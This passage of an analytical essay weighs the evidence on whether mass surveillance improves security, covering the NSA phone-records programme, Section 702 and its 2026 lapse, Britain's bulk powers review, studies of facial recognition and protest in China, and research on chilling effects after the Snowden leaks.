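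Agencies also tend to choose the cases that reviewers see, and they have an incentive to choose good ones. A favourable review therefore shows that a programme has worked at least sometimes, but not how often. An unfavourable review is more informative, because if none of an agency's best examples holds up, the programme probably has little value. In either case, reviewers cannot count the plots that people abandoned for fear of surveillance, or the leads that analysts missed because they were busy with useless ones.

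### The phone-records programme

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 the FISA court approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Certain phone companies had to hand over nearly all their call records every day. The records were metadata (the numbers on each call and its date, time and length), and the NSA kept them for five years.

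Analysts searched the records by "contact chaining". They started with a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated NSA officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The database returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with those (the third). If each person has 50 contacts and no two people share a contact, three hops from one seed reach 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550 numbers.

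People share many contacts, so the typical result would be smaller, though one busy switchboard in the chain could make it much larger. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, but at 127,550 numbers each, 300 seeds could reach about 38 million. From late 2012, the court let the NSA run the searches automatically for all approved seeds and store the results separately. Analysts could search those results without showing new grounds for suspicion.

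In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, NSA Director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events around the world. That figure combined cases from the phone records program and Section 702. Within months, officials acknowledged that only 13 of the 54 cases had any connection to the United States, and that the phone records had been essential in one or two at most.

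The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five members from both parties, then examined the programme with access to classified documents. Its chairman summarised the findings for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. It also found that the records had never directly helped uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

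That suspect appears to have been Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2020 but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. The judges had read the classified file, and wrote that it did not support the impression officials had given the public of the programme's importance.

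Researchers at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion without secret files. They reviewed 225 terrorism cases since 2001 and found that the phone records had helped start the investigation in at most 1.8 percent of them, or about four.

Bulk collection produced poor results mainly because the FBI could already ask a phone company for a known suspect's records. It added speed, a longer history and the ability to search several companies at once, but the board found that it largely duplicated the FBI's own work. The board's majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, partly because the records of the whole country cannot all be "relevant" to an investigation.

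### The dissents and "peace of mind"

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the programme should continue with tighter privacy rules. According to Medine, Brand argued that its usefulness might not become clear until the country faced another large plot, when a quick search across companies could be critical. Cook valued it as a way to decide which leads deserved attention and to check intelligence from other sources. Both stressed that the NSA did not collect the content of calls or the names of callers.

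Brand has a point, because we can learn little about rare events from seven years without a success. If the records would make a concrete difference *r* times a year on average, in independent cases, the chance of seeing no such case in seven years is e^(−7*r*). That chance is about 70 percent for a programme that makes a difference once every 20 years, and about 3 percent for one that does so every other year. The board's finding is therefore strong evidence that the programme does not regularly foil plots, but the programme might still make a difference once in a generation.

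But the same reasoning would justify almost any database. The board's majority preferred a rule from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks, under which the government must show that a power materially improves security.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, proposed a different measure, "peace of mind". He told senators that after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the agencies had used their tools to check whether there was a further plot in New York. A search that finds nothing can save hundreds of agents from chasing a threat that does not exist. The board accepted that this had some value, but questioned whether the public should let the government collect everyone's phone records to help confirm that there is no threat to the country.

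Officials told the *Washington Post* in February 2014 that the NSA was collecting less than 30 percent of American call records, largely because many mobile calls were missing. With a database this incomplete, a search that found no accomplice would have been only mildly reassuring.

### The narrower successor

Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of June 2015, and the NSA stopped that November. Phone companies now kept the records. The NSA could ask the FISA court to approve a particular search term, such as a suspect's number, and receive records up to two hops away. The number of targets was tiny, but the number of records was not, as ODNI's yearly figures show:

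| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39 million |

The totals include duplicates, since two companies may each report the same call. Even so, they show how far two hops can reach.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new law, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It shut the programme down early in 2019. According to a PCLOB report of February 2020, the programme cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information that the FBI did not already have. One of the two led to nothing, and the other led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

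The NSA's decision is better evidence than any outsider's opinion, because the agency knew exactly what the records had produced and had no obvious reason to give up a power. Besides the program's low value, it cited cost and the difficulty of keeping the data lawful. Terrorists had also moved from phone calls to encrypted apps, so a tool that was useless in 2018 might have been more useful in 2002. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the legal authority, which expired in March 2020.

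### Why Section 702 did better

The same five board members reached a much more favourable view of Section 702 six months after their report on the phone records. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes about 50 counterterrorism cases in which the section played a part. In about 20 it supported an existing investigation, and in about 30 it gave the first lead to unknown people or plots. Together the cases led to well over 100 arrests. About 15 had some connection to the United States and about 40 were entirely foreign. (The figures are approximate, so the two counts do not match exactly.)

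In the best-known case, in September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to the courier, urgently asking how to mix explosives. The NSA passed the message to the FBI, which identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed Zazi to New York, where he and others planned to bomb the subway within the week. Zazi realised the police were watching him, returned to Colorado, and later pleaded guilty. The board thought the plot might have succeeded without the NSA's tip.

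Another published example is weaker. Monitoring of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to Khalid Ouazzani in Kansas City, who had links to people once involved in a plot against the New York Stock Exchange. Officials said in 2013 that they had stopped an attack, but according to the board, the plotters had already abandoned the idea at an early stage. The arrests were for the separate, serious crime of supporting al-Qaeda.

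The government has since published other examples. It says Section 702 helped it identify the hackers who shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021 and recover most of the ransom, and contributed to the 2022 strike that killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri. It also says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Analysts therefore use the information a great deal, but the figure doesn't measure how much of it they could have obtained elsewhere or whether it changed a decision.

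The PCLOB report explains the difference by noting that under Section 702 the NSA monitors people it already knows something about, so it is "perhaps unsurprising" that the programme produces a lot of useful information. In base-rate terms, an analyst who starts with an al-Qaeda courier's inbox is searching a group with a far higher proportion of plotters than the US population.

The NSA also received the content of the messages. Zazi's question about explosives showed at once that he was dangerous, whereas a list of calls would have shown only that he knew someone in Pakistan, as many thousands of harmless people do. Foreign targets are also often beyond the reach of American courts and police, so there are fewer other ways to get the same information.

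The Zazi case supports surveillance of known suspects more than surveillance of everyone. According to press reports from 2013, British police had found the courier's email address in an earlier investigation. The board acknowledged that in some such cases the government could have obtained an ordinary FISA order, though that can take weeks and requires more evidence. Section 702 lets analysts cover many more people, including some who merely know something about a suspect. Section 702 had 89,138 targets in 2013, about a quarter of the 2025 number, and nobody has published how many of the additional targets produced anything useful.

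In September 2023 the board reviewed the section again and still found it valuable. But its three-member majority, over two dissents, recommended requiring the FISA court's approval for searches of the data for particular Americans. The majority saw much less evidence that these searches were useful than that the foreign collection was. The board can no longer easily repeat the review, because President Trump left it without a quorum in January 2025.

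### Anderson's British review

David Anderson, a barrister who was then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, made the best case for bulk collection. In 2016, Parliament was debating a surveillance law, and the opposition wanted an independent opinion on whether the intelligence agencies needed its bulk powers. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) examined four of these powers: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring phone and internet metadata in bulk, hacking many devices at once, and holding large personal datasets such as travel records.

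Anderson's team studied about 60 cases the agencies had provided, along with the underlying intelligence reports and internal documents. Their questions to about 85 intelligence officials included whether other methods would have worked. Anderson concluded that three of the powers had a proven operational case, and that bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used, had a distinct but unproven one. Other methods, where they existed, were often slower, less effective, more dangerous or more intrusive.

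Anderson accepted the PCLOB's conclusion about Section 215 but argued that it did not apply to the British power, even though that power also covered phone records in bulk. The British agencies used their data for more purposes, including counter-espionage, and far more often. MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to search it in 2015, while the NSA used fewer than 300 identifiers as starting points for searches in 2012. The British agencies also kept the data for one year, while the NSA kept its data for five.

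The reviewers also applied different tests. The PCLOB asked whether the phone records had changed the outcome of an investigation, while Anderson asked whether the powers were useful and whether the alternatives were worse. A programme that lets MI5 find a suspect's associates in an hour instead of a week would pass Anderson's test, but it would pass the PCLOB's only if the time saved changed the outcome. Saving that time can matter when an attack is being planned, so Anderson's finding that the powers were useful deserves weight, though it does not establish that they saved lives.

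Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties group, objected that Anderson had not tested whether the powers were necessary. It also pointed out that security clearance can take six months, longer than the whole review. That limited the reviewers to people who already had clearance, many of whom had ties to the state. One member of Anderson's team had been a senior official at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA.

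The objection about clearance is fair and would apply to almost any quick review. The objection about necessity is only partly right. Anderson did ask about alternatives, but his terms of reference left Parliament to decide whether the benefit justified the intrusion. He stressed this limit in a note on the report's release (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, *Bulk Powers Review*, 2016), and said that he had published the report without redactions or a secret annex. Readers can therefore follow his whole argument, but they cannot check the files behind it.

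### The lapse of Section 702

In the weeks before Section 702 lapsed, Congress seemed close to extending it for three years with modest reforms, according to Michigan Public. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats who normally support the law refused to vote for it.

The main dispute, an older one, is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for a particular American. A group of lawmakers from both parties wants to require one. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can read a suspect's tax return in a fraud case. The comparison is weak because a taxpayer knowingly sends the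 return to the government, while someone who emails a cousin abroad does not knowingly give the government that email. The government could collect it without a warrant only because its target was the cousin.

A warrant rule could still reduce safety, and there is a little evidence of how much. The FBI reduced its searches for Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94 percent, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If most of the earlier searches had been important, one would expect officials who want the law renewed to name cases that went wrong without them, but none seem to have done so in public. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the FBI does not track all its searches, according to testimony to Congress in January by Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer who supports a warrant rule.

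Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a quick vote, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who wants a warrant rule, says he has never felt so close to real reform. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. The outcome was still open on 4 December, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* appeared.

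Almost nothing has changed since Section 702 lapsed in June. Collection continues under the court's last yearly approval, companies that refuse to hand over messages risk fines of $250,000 a day, and analysts can search the data as before. The quiet summer and autumn therefore do not show whether the country needs the programme, and an attack would not have shown it either.

Current and former officials also disagreed about the danger of letting Section 702 lapse. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), a press release from the Senate Republican Leader, quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that the country "couldn't go without 702" for six months. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk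 that Congress could avoid.

A real test could begin on 17 March 2027 if Congress does nothing. The government would then generally need an ordinary FISA order, with probable cause, for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could not do this for all of its some 350,000 targets, because many would not meet the standard and, at one working day per application, the paperwork alone would take about 1,600 lawyers a full year. The agencies would have to choose, and their choices would show which targets they value most.

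Even then, the number of attacks would be a poor measure, because attacks are rare and the agencies would use other methods. They can already collect foreign communications from outside the United States under a presidential order. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to identify the targets it might lose, find other ways to monitor them and, if necessary, draft a new order to fill the gap. The list of targets would be the most useful part for a reviewer. If officials wrote it before March, outsiders with security clearances could check a year later how much had been lost and whether it mattered.

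### China and Singapore

Anderson lists China among the countries that carry out this kind of bulk collection. China seems to have no equivalent of the PCLOB or Anderson reports, and no institution outside the Communist Party could demand one. The government publishes totals instead. Its 2019 white paper on Xinjiang said that since 2014 the authorities there had broken up 1,588 violent and terrorist gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. The paper did not explain how many of these cases began with surveillance data, or what counted as terrorism. It also reported that the authorities had punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities, which suggests that much of the campaign had little to do with violence.

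Singapore publishes more about individual cases. Its 2003 white paper on Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant network that had planned to bomb embassies and other targets in the city, traced the investigation to a 2001 tip from a member of the public. Officers of the Internal Security Department then carried out targeted surveillance of the suspect and his associates.

Singapore's closest equivalent to an outside reviewer with security clearance is the advisory board that examines detentions without trial under the Internal Security Act. A Supreme Court judge chairs the board, and its members can see secret evidence. They decide whether to recommend a detainee's release. This gives them a reason to ask how strong the evidence is, but not to ask whether the state needed to monitor everyone else to find it.

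## Statistical studies of surveillance and protest in China

The Chinese government treats protest as a threat to public order, alongside crime and terrorism, so by its standard, cameras that stop workers from gathering outside a company that owes them wages make the country safer. Two studies suggest that surveillance in China helps suppress opposition. One found that police buy facial recognition after local unrest and that the purchases weaken later unrest. The other found that counties with new surveillance systems detained more activists, while their welfare spending grew more slowly. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the technology from the effects of censorship and other policing.

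### Police purchases after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest in China with government procurement contracts. The unrest records came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, and covered 9,267 episodes from 2014 to 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The procurement records covered almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019, from which the researchers picked out those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

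They then followed China's prefectures, most of which consist of a city and the counties around it, from one quarter to the next. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events (one standard deviation), its police bought roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the following quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Unrest varied widely, and the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter. Police also bought more cameras after unrest. In the year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits did desk work, which suggests that they were using the software.

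This pattern alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more disputes and more money for its police. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrumental variable. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city can affect whether unrest occurs there too. The storm should not affect how much software the police buy months later, except through the unrest it prevented or provoked. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest. Police bought more software after quarters in which the weather had made unrest more likely.

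The weather-based estimate was 0.38, almost twice the simple one. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to the simple estimate.

### The effect on later unrest

It is harder to measure what the software does to unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a plain comparison would mislead, as it would for cameras and crime. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of the software. In simplified form, their equation is:

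unrest = *a* × (favourable weather) + *b* × (facial recognition bought so far) + *c* × (favourable weather × facial recognition bought so far)

If the software helps police contain unrest, *c* should be negative. The estimates are 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *c*, so one standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of favourable weather by 25%. Weather that would otherwise have led to about 17 extra events in three months led to about 13. The margin of error is wide, from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

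The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and many cameras, whereas cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks had no clear effect. This counts against the idea that places that buy new technology have less unrest simply because they are better governed.

When the weather was average, the software made almost no difference to unrest, so the finding does not show that facial recognition stops protest in general. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

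Companies also benefited. After a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency, though few firms exported. Competitors without contracts did not seem to be harmed. Police spending against unrest therefore also subsidizes the industry, and some of the resulting products go to governments abroad.

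### Arrests instead of benefits

Xu Xu's 2020 article *To Repress or to Co-opt?* offers a theory of why rulers want digital surveillance. It starts from the fact that people in a dictatorship hide their opinions because they fear punishment. The ruler knows that many people are mildly dissatisfied and that a few determined opponents could organise them, but cannot tell who those opponents are. Arresting people at random would anger everyone. It is safer to give everybody benefits such as clinics and pensions, which keep the moderates content enough that few of them would join a protest.

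Surveillance can make detentions a less expensive way to prevent unrest than public services, because it reveals the organisers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a county of 500,000 people would stay calm if the government spent an extra 100 yuan per person on services, or 50 million yuan in total. Detaining 50 organisers at 200,000 yuan each would cost only 10 million yuan, but the police would have to know whom to detain. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance leads to more arrests and fewer public benefits.

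To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, the police ministry's national information network. Its first phase, which the earliest places finished by 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a watch list for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted police in their home area, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in about 50 counties in 2008, 130 more in 2010 and 470 more in 2012. Because counties got the systems at different times, Xu could compare them using difference-in-differences.

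| Outcome | System tested | Change relative to other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Political detentions | Cameras | 0.08 to 0.10 more per county a year (average 0.13) |
| Welfare spending | Databases | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Spending on agriculture | Databases | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
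| Spending on education | Databases | No clear change |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Grain production | Cameras | 4.7 percent lower |

The lower figures for benefits mean that they grew more slowly in these counties, not that governments cut them outright.

The detentions come from a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, which certainly misses some cases. An extra 0.1 detentions per county nearly doubles the average rate, but adds only about 60 detentions a year across the roughly 650 counties with the new cameras. Such a small increase is consistent with the theory that police pick out organisers. By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that police may have already detained most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance.

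The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on benefits. Detentions followed almost the same path in both groups of counties before the last wave of cameras arrived, and the result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang are excluded. The spending results rest on only two years of data after the first phase (2006 and 2007). Xu also identified the early finishers from a list of about 40 prefectural police bureaus that the ministry had commended for excellent work. Such bureaus may have won bigger budgets anyway because they were ambitious.

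The fall in grain production is the least convincing result. Xu treats it as a sign that local governments neglected farming once they could control dissent more easily. But street cameras have no obvious effect on harvests, and the counties that got them may have been building on farmland faster than others. Xu adjusts for land area and industrial output, which should remove some of this difference but perhaps not all.

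### Censorship and missing protests

The finding that facial recognition weakens unrest depends on news reports, which officials can suppress. If police forces that bought the software also became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest did not. The weather method does not solve this problem. If officials hid a quarter of all events, the effect of favourable weather on recorded events would also shrink by about a quarter, which is the size of the reduction that Beraja and colleagues found.

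They argue that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which probably worry censors to different degrees. Their totals were close to counts based on Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

More recent evidence makes their first argument look weaker, at least for social media. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has logged protests in China since June 2022, using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Its *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, from the second half of 2025 had disappeared by January 2026. The share was about 80 percent for protests in Beijing and Xinjiang, although most of those were about labour disputes, and 81 percent for posts showing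 violence against protesters. Censorship therefore seems to be heaviest where policing is heaviest, which could bias the facial recognition study's results. However, these are social media posts from years after the period that study covers, so they make the problem plausible but don't prove that it occurred.

News-based counts also seem to miss many protests. Freedom House logged 5,343 events in 2025, while GDELT recorded an average of about 1,300 a year between 2014 and 2020, most of which were not protests. The two sources define events differently, and protest may well have grown, but these differences probably do not explain the whole gap.

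Censorship can distort protest counts, as figures from 2026 show. In February the internet regulator told platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) logged 846 events between April and June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, and estimated that protest posts on Douyin had halved. A Taiwanese news report, *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), put the next quarter's count at 948, down 33 percent from a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the fall to the campaign. A researcher who did not know about the campaign might have attributed the fall to any cameras the police had installed the year before. The 44 percent rise that Freedom House reported for 2025 may be exaggerated because a similar campaign early in 2024 had reduced that year's posts.

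Official figures on pay disputes do not depend on what censors leave online. Workers took 665,000 such disputes to local labour offices in 2024, up from 109,000 in 2007, according to Freedom House. Some of the rise may reflect workers' greater willingness to file complaints, but the grievances behind many protests do not seem to have shrunk while China built most of its camera network.

### Police, informants and neighbourhood staff

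Chinese authorities were paying for many things besides facial recognition. Domestic security spending rose 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR (2024), an American public radio station. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for police hiring and got nearly the same result, but they did not measure the work of informants or neighbourhood staff, or payments to settle disputes. In Xu's study, counties with new databases also spent more on policing in general. Both studies therefore probably measure the combined effect of software and other security measures.

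Minxin Pei thinks people are the more important part of China's surveillance. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates from local government yearbooks that 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, act as general informants, most of them unpaid. The estimate excludes specialised informants whom police recruit. Two watch lists together cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. Pei calls the informant figure a rough estimate, and the yearbooks contain only what local officials chose to publish.

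Cameras mainly record what people do in public, and a target can wear a mask or leave a phone at home, so local officials and informants have to check in person where people on the lists are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, a team of five may watch a single person. Watching everyone on the lists this way would take at least 36 million people, more than twice Pei's highest estimate of the number of general informants, so the authorities have to concentrate on a few.

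Pei also points out that most accounts of China's high-tech surveillance rely on procurement records, because the details of how the systems work are secret. The facial recognition study has the same limitation, since a contract shows that a police force bought software but not that officers use it well.

If Pei is right, facial recognition would work much less well for a government without China's informants, even if it bought the same products. The system could also weaken in China, where local governments pay about 85 percent of domestic security costs and many are short of money. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population into protest or similar activity. Watch lists are also little help against protests by people who have never protested before. Freedom House has recorded at least 28 cases since 2024 in which one person's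 death or suffering brought hundreds of people onto the streets.

Pei attributes the party's hold on power only partly to surveillance, because decades of economic growth also left fewer people discontented. Protests over money have continued despite surveillance. Workers led 54 percent of the events that Freedom House logged in the last quarter of 2025, most of them probably over unpaid wages. These protests do not contradict the two statistical studies, since there might have been more without surveillance, but they suggest that the authorities are better at stopping organised opposition than wage protests.

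### Who gains from fewer protests

Official accounts treat a fall in protests as a gain in order, but if surveillance caused the fall, it is also a loss of freedom, because the freedom to protest is a civil liberty. *China*, an October 2026 update from Civicus Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, gives the country the group's lowest rating, "closed", and reports that the authorities quickly repress protests. Freedom House recorded some form of repression in at least a quarter of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13 percent in 2023.

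Many protests are also about the protesters' own safety, including some by victims of medical malpractice, dangerous workplaces or unsafe schools and by victims' families. Censors had deleted 75 percent of the Douyin posts about such protests in Freedom House's sample. If police stop these protests before they start, a dangerous factory may stay open longer. Residents would then lose some safety as well as some freedom, and only the officials responsible would be more secure. If Xu is right about welfare spending, residents also get less from the state because it no longer needs to win them over.

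Residents may still benefit from the same equipment. Cameras in Chinese cities probably reduce street crime, as the national study of cameras found, and people who live near a violent riot would want police to stop it. The evidence on unrest is of little use for judging this benefit, because most of the events in GDELT's count were demands and threats.

Where police put equipment is a better guide to its purpose. Beraja and colleagues found that police buy more facial recognition and cameras after unrest. The campaign group Tibet Watch reports that police in Tibet have deployed drones especially in areas prone to protest, according to a summary in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026). But police might also buy more after a rise in robberies, and neither statistical study compares purchases after protests with purchases after robberies. Researchers could do so with the same contracts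 and local crime figures. If purchases followed protests much more closely than robberies, that would be strong evidence that the equipment is mainly for regime security.

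## Experiments and traffic data on self-censorship

Surveillance can prevent a protest without an arrest if people stay home because they expect the police to identify them. Social scientists call it a chilling effect when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because someone may be watching. Critics of mass surveillance cite this harm more often than any other. Studies have found fairly small drops in reading and searching about sensitive topics after the Snowden leaks, while experiments on speech have had mixed results. The best evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany, whose secret police relied on informers.

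### Measuring what people did not do

Someone who decides not to search for "dirty bomb" leaves the same record as someone who never thought of it, but researchers can ask people whether they have held back. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28 percent of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the surveillance revelations. But worried members were probably more likely to respond, and people may misjudge their own behaviour. *The Conforming Effect*, by Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, draws on psychological research in which people under surveillance conform to group norms without noticing.

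American courts have been sceptical of claims that surveillance has a chilling effect. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilians, ruling that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for evidence of actual or threatened harm. In February 2013 it called similar claims about FISA surveillance "too speculative".

Because researchers do not know whom the NSA watches, many studies compare behaviour before and after the Snowden leaks began in June 2013. These studies measure the effect of learning about surveillance, so the same method might find no change in a country where everyone already assumes that the state is listening, even if people there censored themselves constantly.

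### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Their subjects, such as "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism", came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles had over 81 million views in total over that period. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the Snowden leaks of June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

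Since views might have been falling anyway, Penney also fitted an equation that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

views = *a* + *b* × (months since the start) + *c* × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + *d* × (months since June 2013)

Here *c* is the immediate change and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. With all 48 articles, views dropped at once by about a third, and the trend did not clearly change. The article on Hamas distorted this result. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 1.2 million in July 2014, during the war in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24 percent, and monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000. The Hamas article also suggests a limit to the chilling effect, since many people looked up a banned militant group once it was in the news.

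Penney ran the same calculation for other groups of articles:

| Articles | Immediate change in views | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |
| 47 terrorism articles, without Hamas | −24% | Yes |
| 30 most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles | −26% | Yes |
| Security agencies and related topics | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | −2% | No |

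All of Wikipedia lost readers that month, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to surveillance. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. The most sensitive articles lost 24 points more than the infrastructure articles but only 7 more than the security articles. The gap with the security articles widens to 18 points when Penney corrects for the fact that each month's figure tends to resemble the last.

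The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could also explain the drop, since it probably brought extra readers to articles about terrorism that spring. Many would have lost interest by summer without any leak, while interest in bridges would have stayed the same. A spike just before June would also make the earlier trend look steeper and exaggerate the later reversal. The equation has no term for the time of year, so students finishing their courses in June could account for some of the drop. A chilling effect of several percent seems likely, but the data do not establish that it was as large as 24 percent or that it lasted beyond August 2014.

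### Google searches and private tools

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker control better for seasonal effects in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They tracked searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners, including China. Nearly 6,000 online raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

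Searches for the terms that seemed most likely to get people into trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent after the leaks. The drop was 3.3 points on Google's 100-point index in the United States and 1.9 points elsewhere. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend. When Marthews and Tucker repeated the calculation for June 2012, when there was no leak, they found no change.

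The size of the effect has varied between versions of the study. In an early summary, published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker put the fall in the United States at about 5 percent. A 2017 version covered 41 countries and again found a significant fall, according to the literature review in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026).

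The choice of comparison terms may have inflated the estimate. They included 50 of Google's top searches for 2013, some of which presumably became popular because of events after June. Rising interest in those terms would make the relative decline in sensitive searches look larger, and the 2012 check would not reveal this. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because searches for the sensitive terms also fell when measured on their own.

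Some people may have changed tools instead of giving up a topic. Traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, jumped in June 2013, according to a 2020 study that Festic and colleagues summarise. Marthews and Tucker note that it still had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of that year. But sensitive searches are also a small share of the total. If one search in 100 were sensitive, a 10 percent fall in those searches would be 0.1 percent of all searches, and they could all have moved to DuckDuckGo. The number of users of Tor, software that hides a user's location, also rose about fivefold that summer, but Tor's developers attributed the surge mainly to a network of infected computers.

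People who switch tools lose much less freedom than people who stop reading. Switching also makes surveillance less useful, because the agencies lose data about those users, who may include the few people they most want to find.

### Growth in online speech

Sceptics point out that people read and say far more online than they did before the leaks. On Penney's figures, views of English Wikipedia rose by about 114 million a month after June 2013. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Total searches kept growing, while searches for the sensitive words fell slightly. Other scholars expect any chill to fade as people get used to surveillance.

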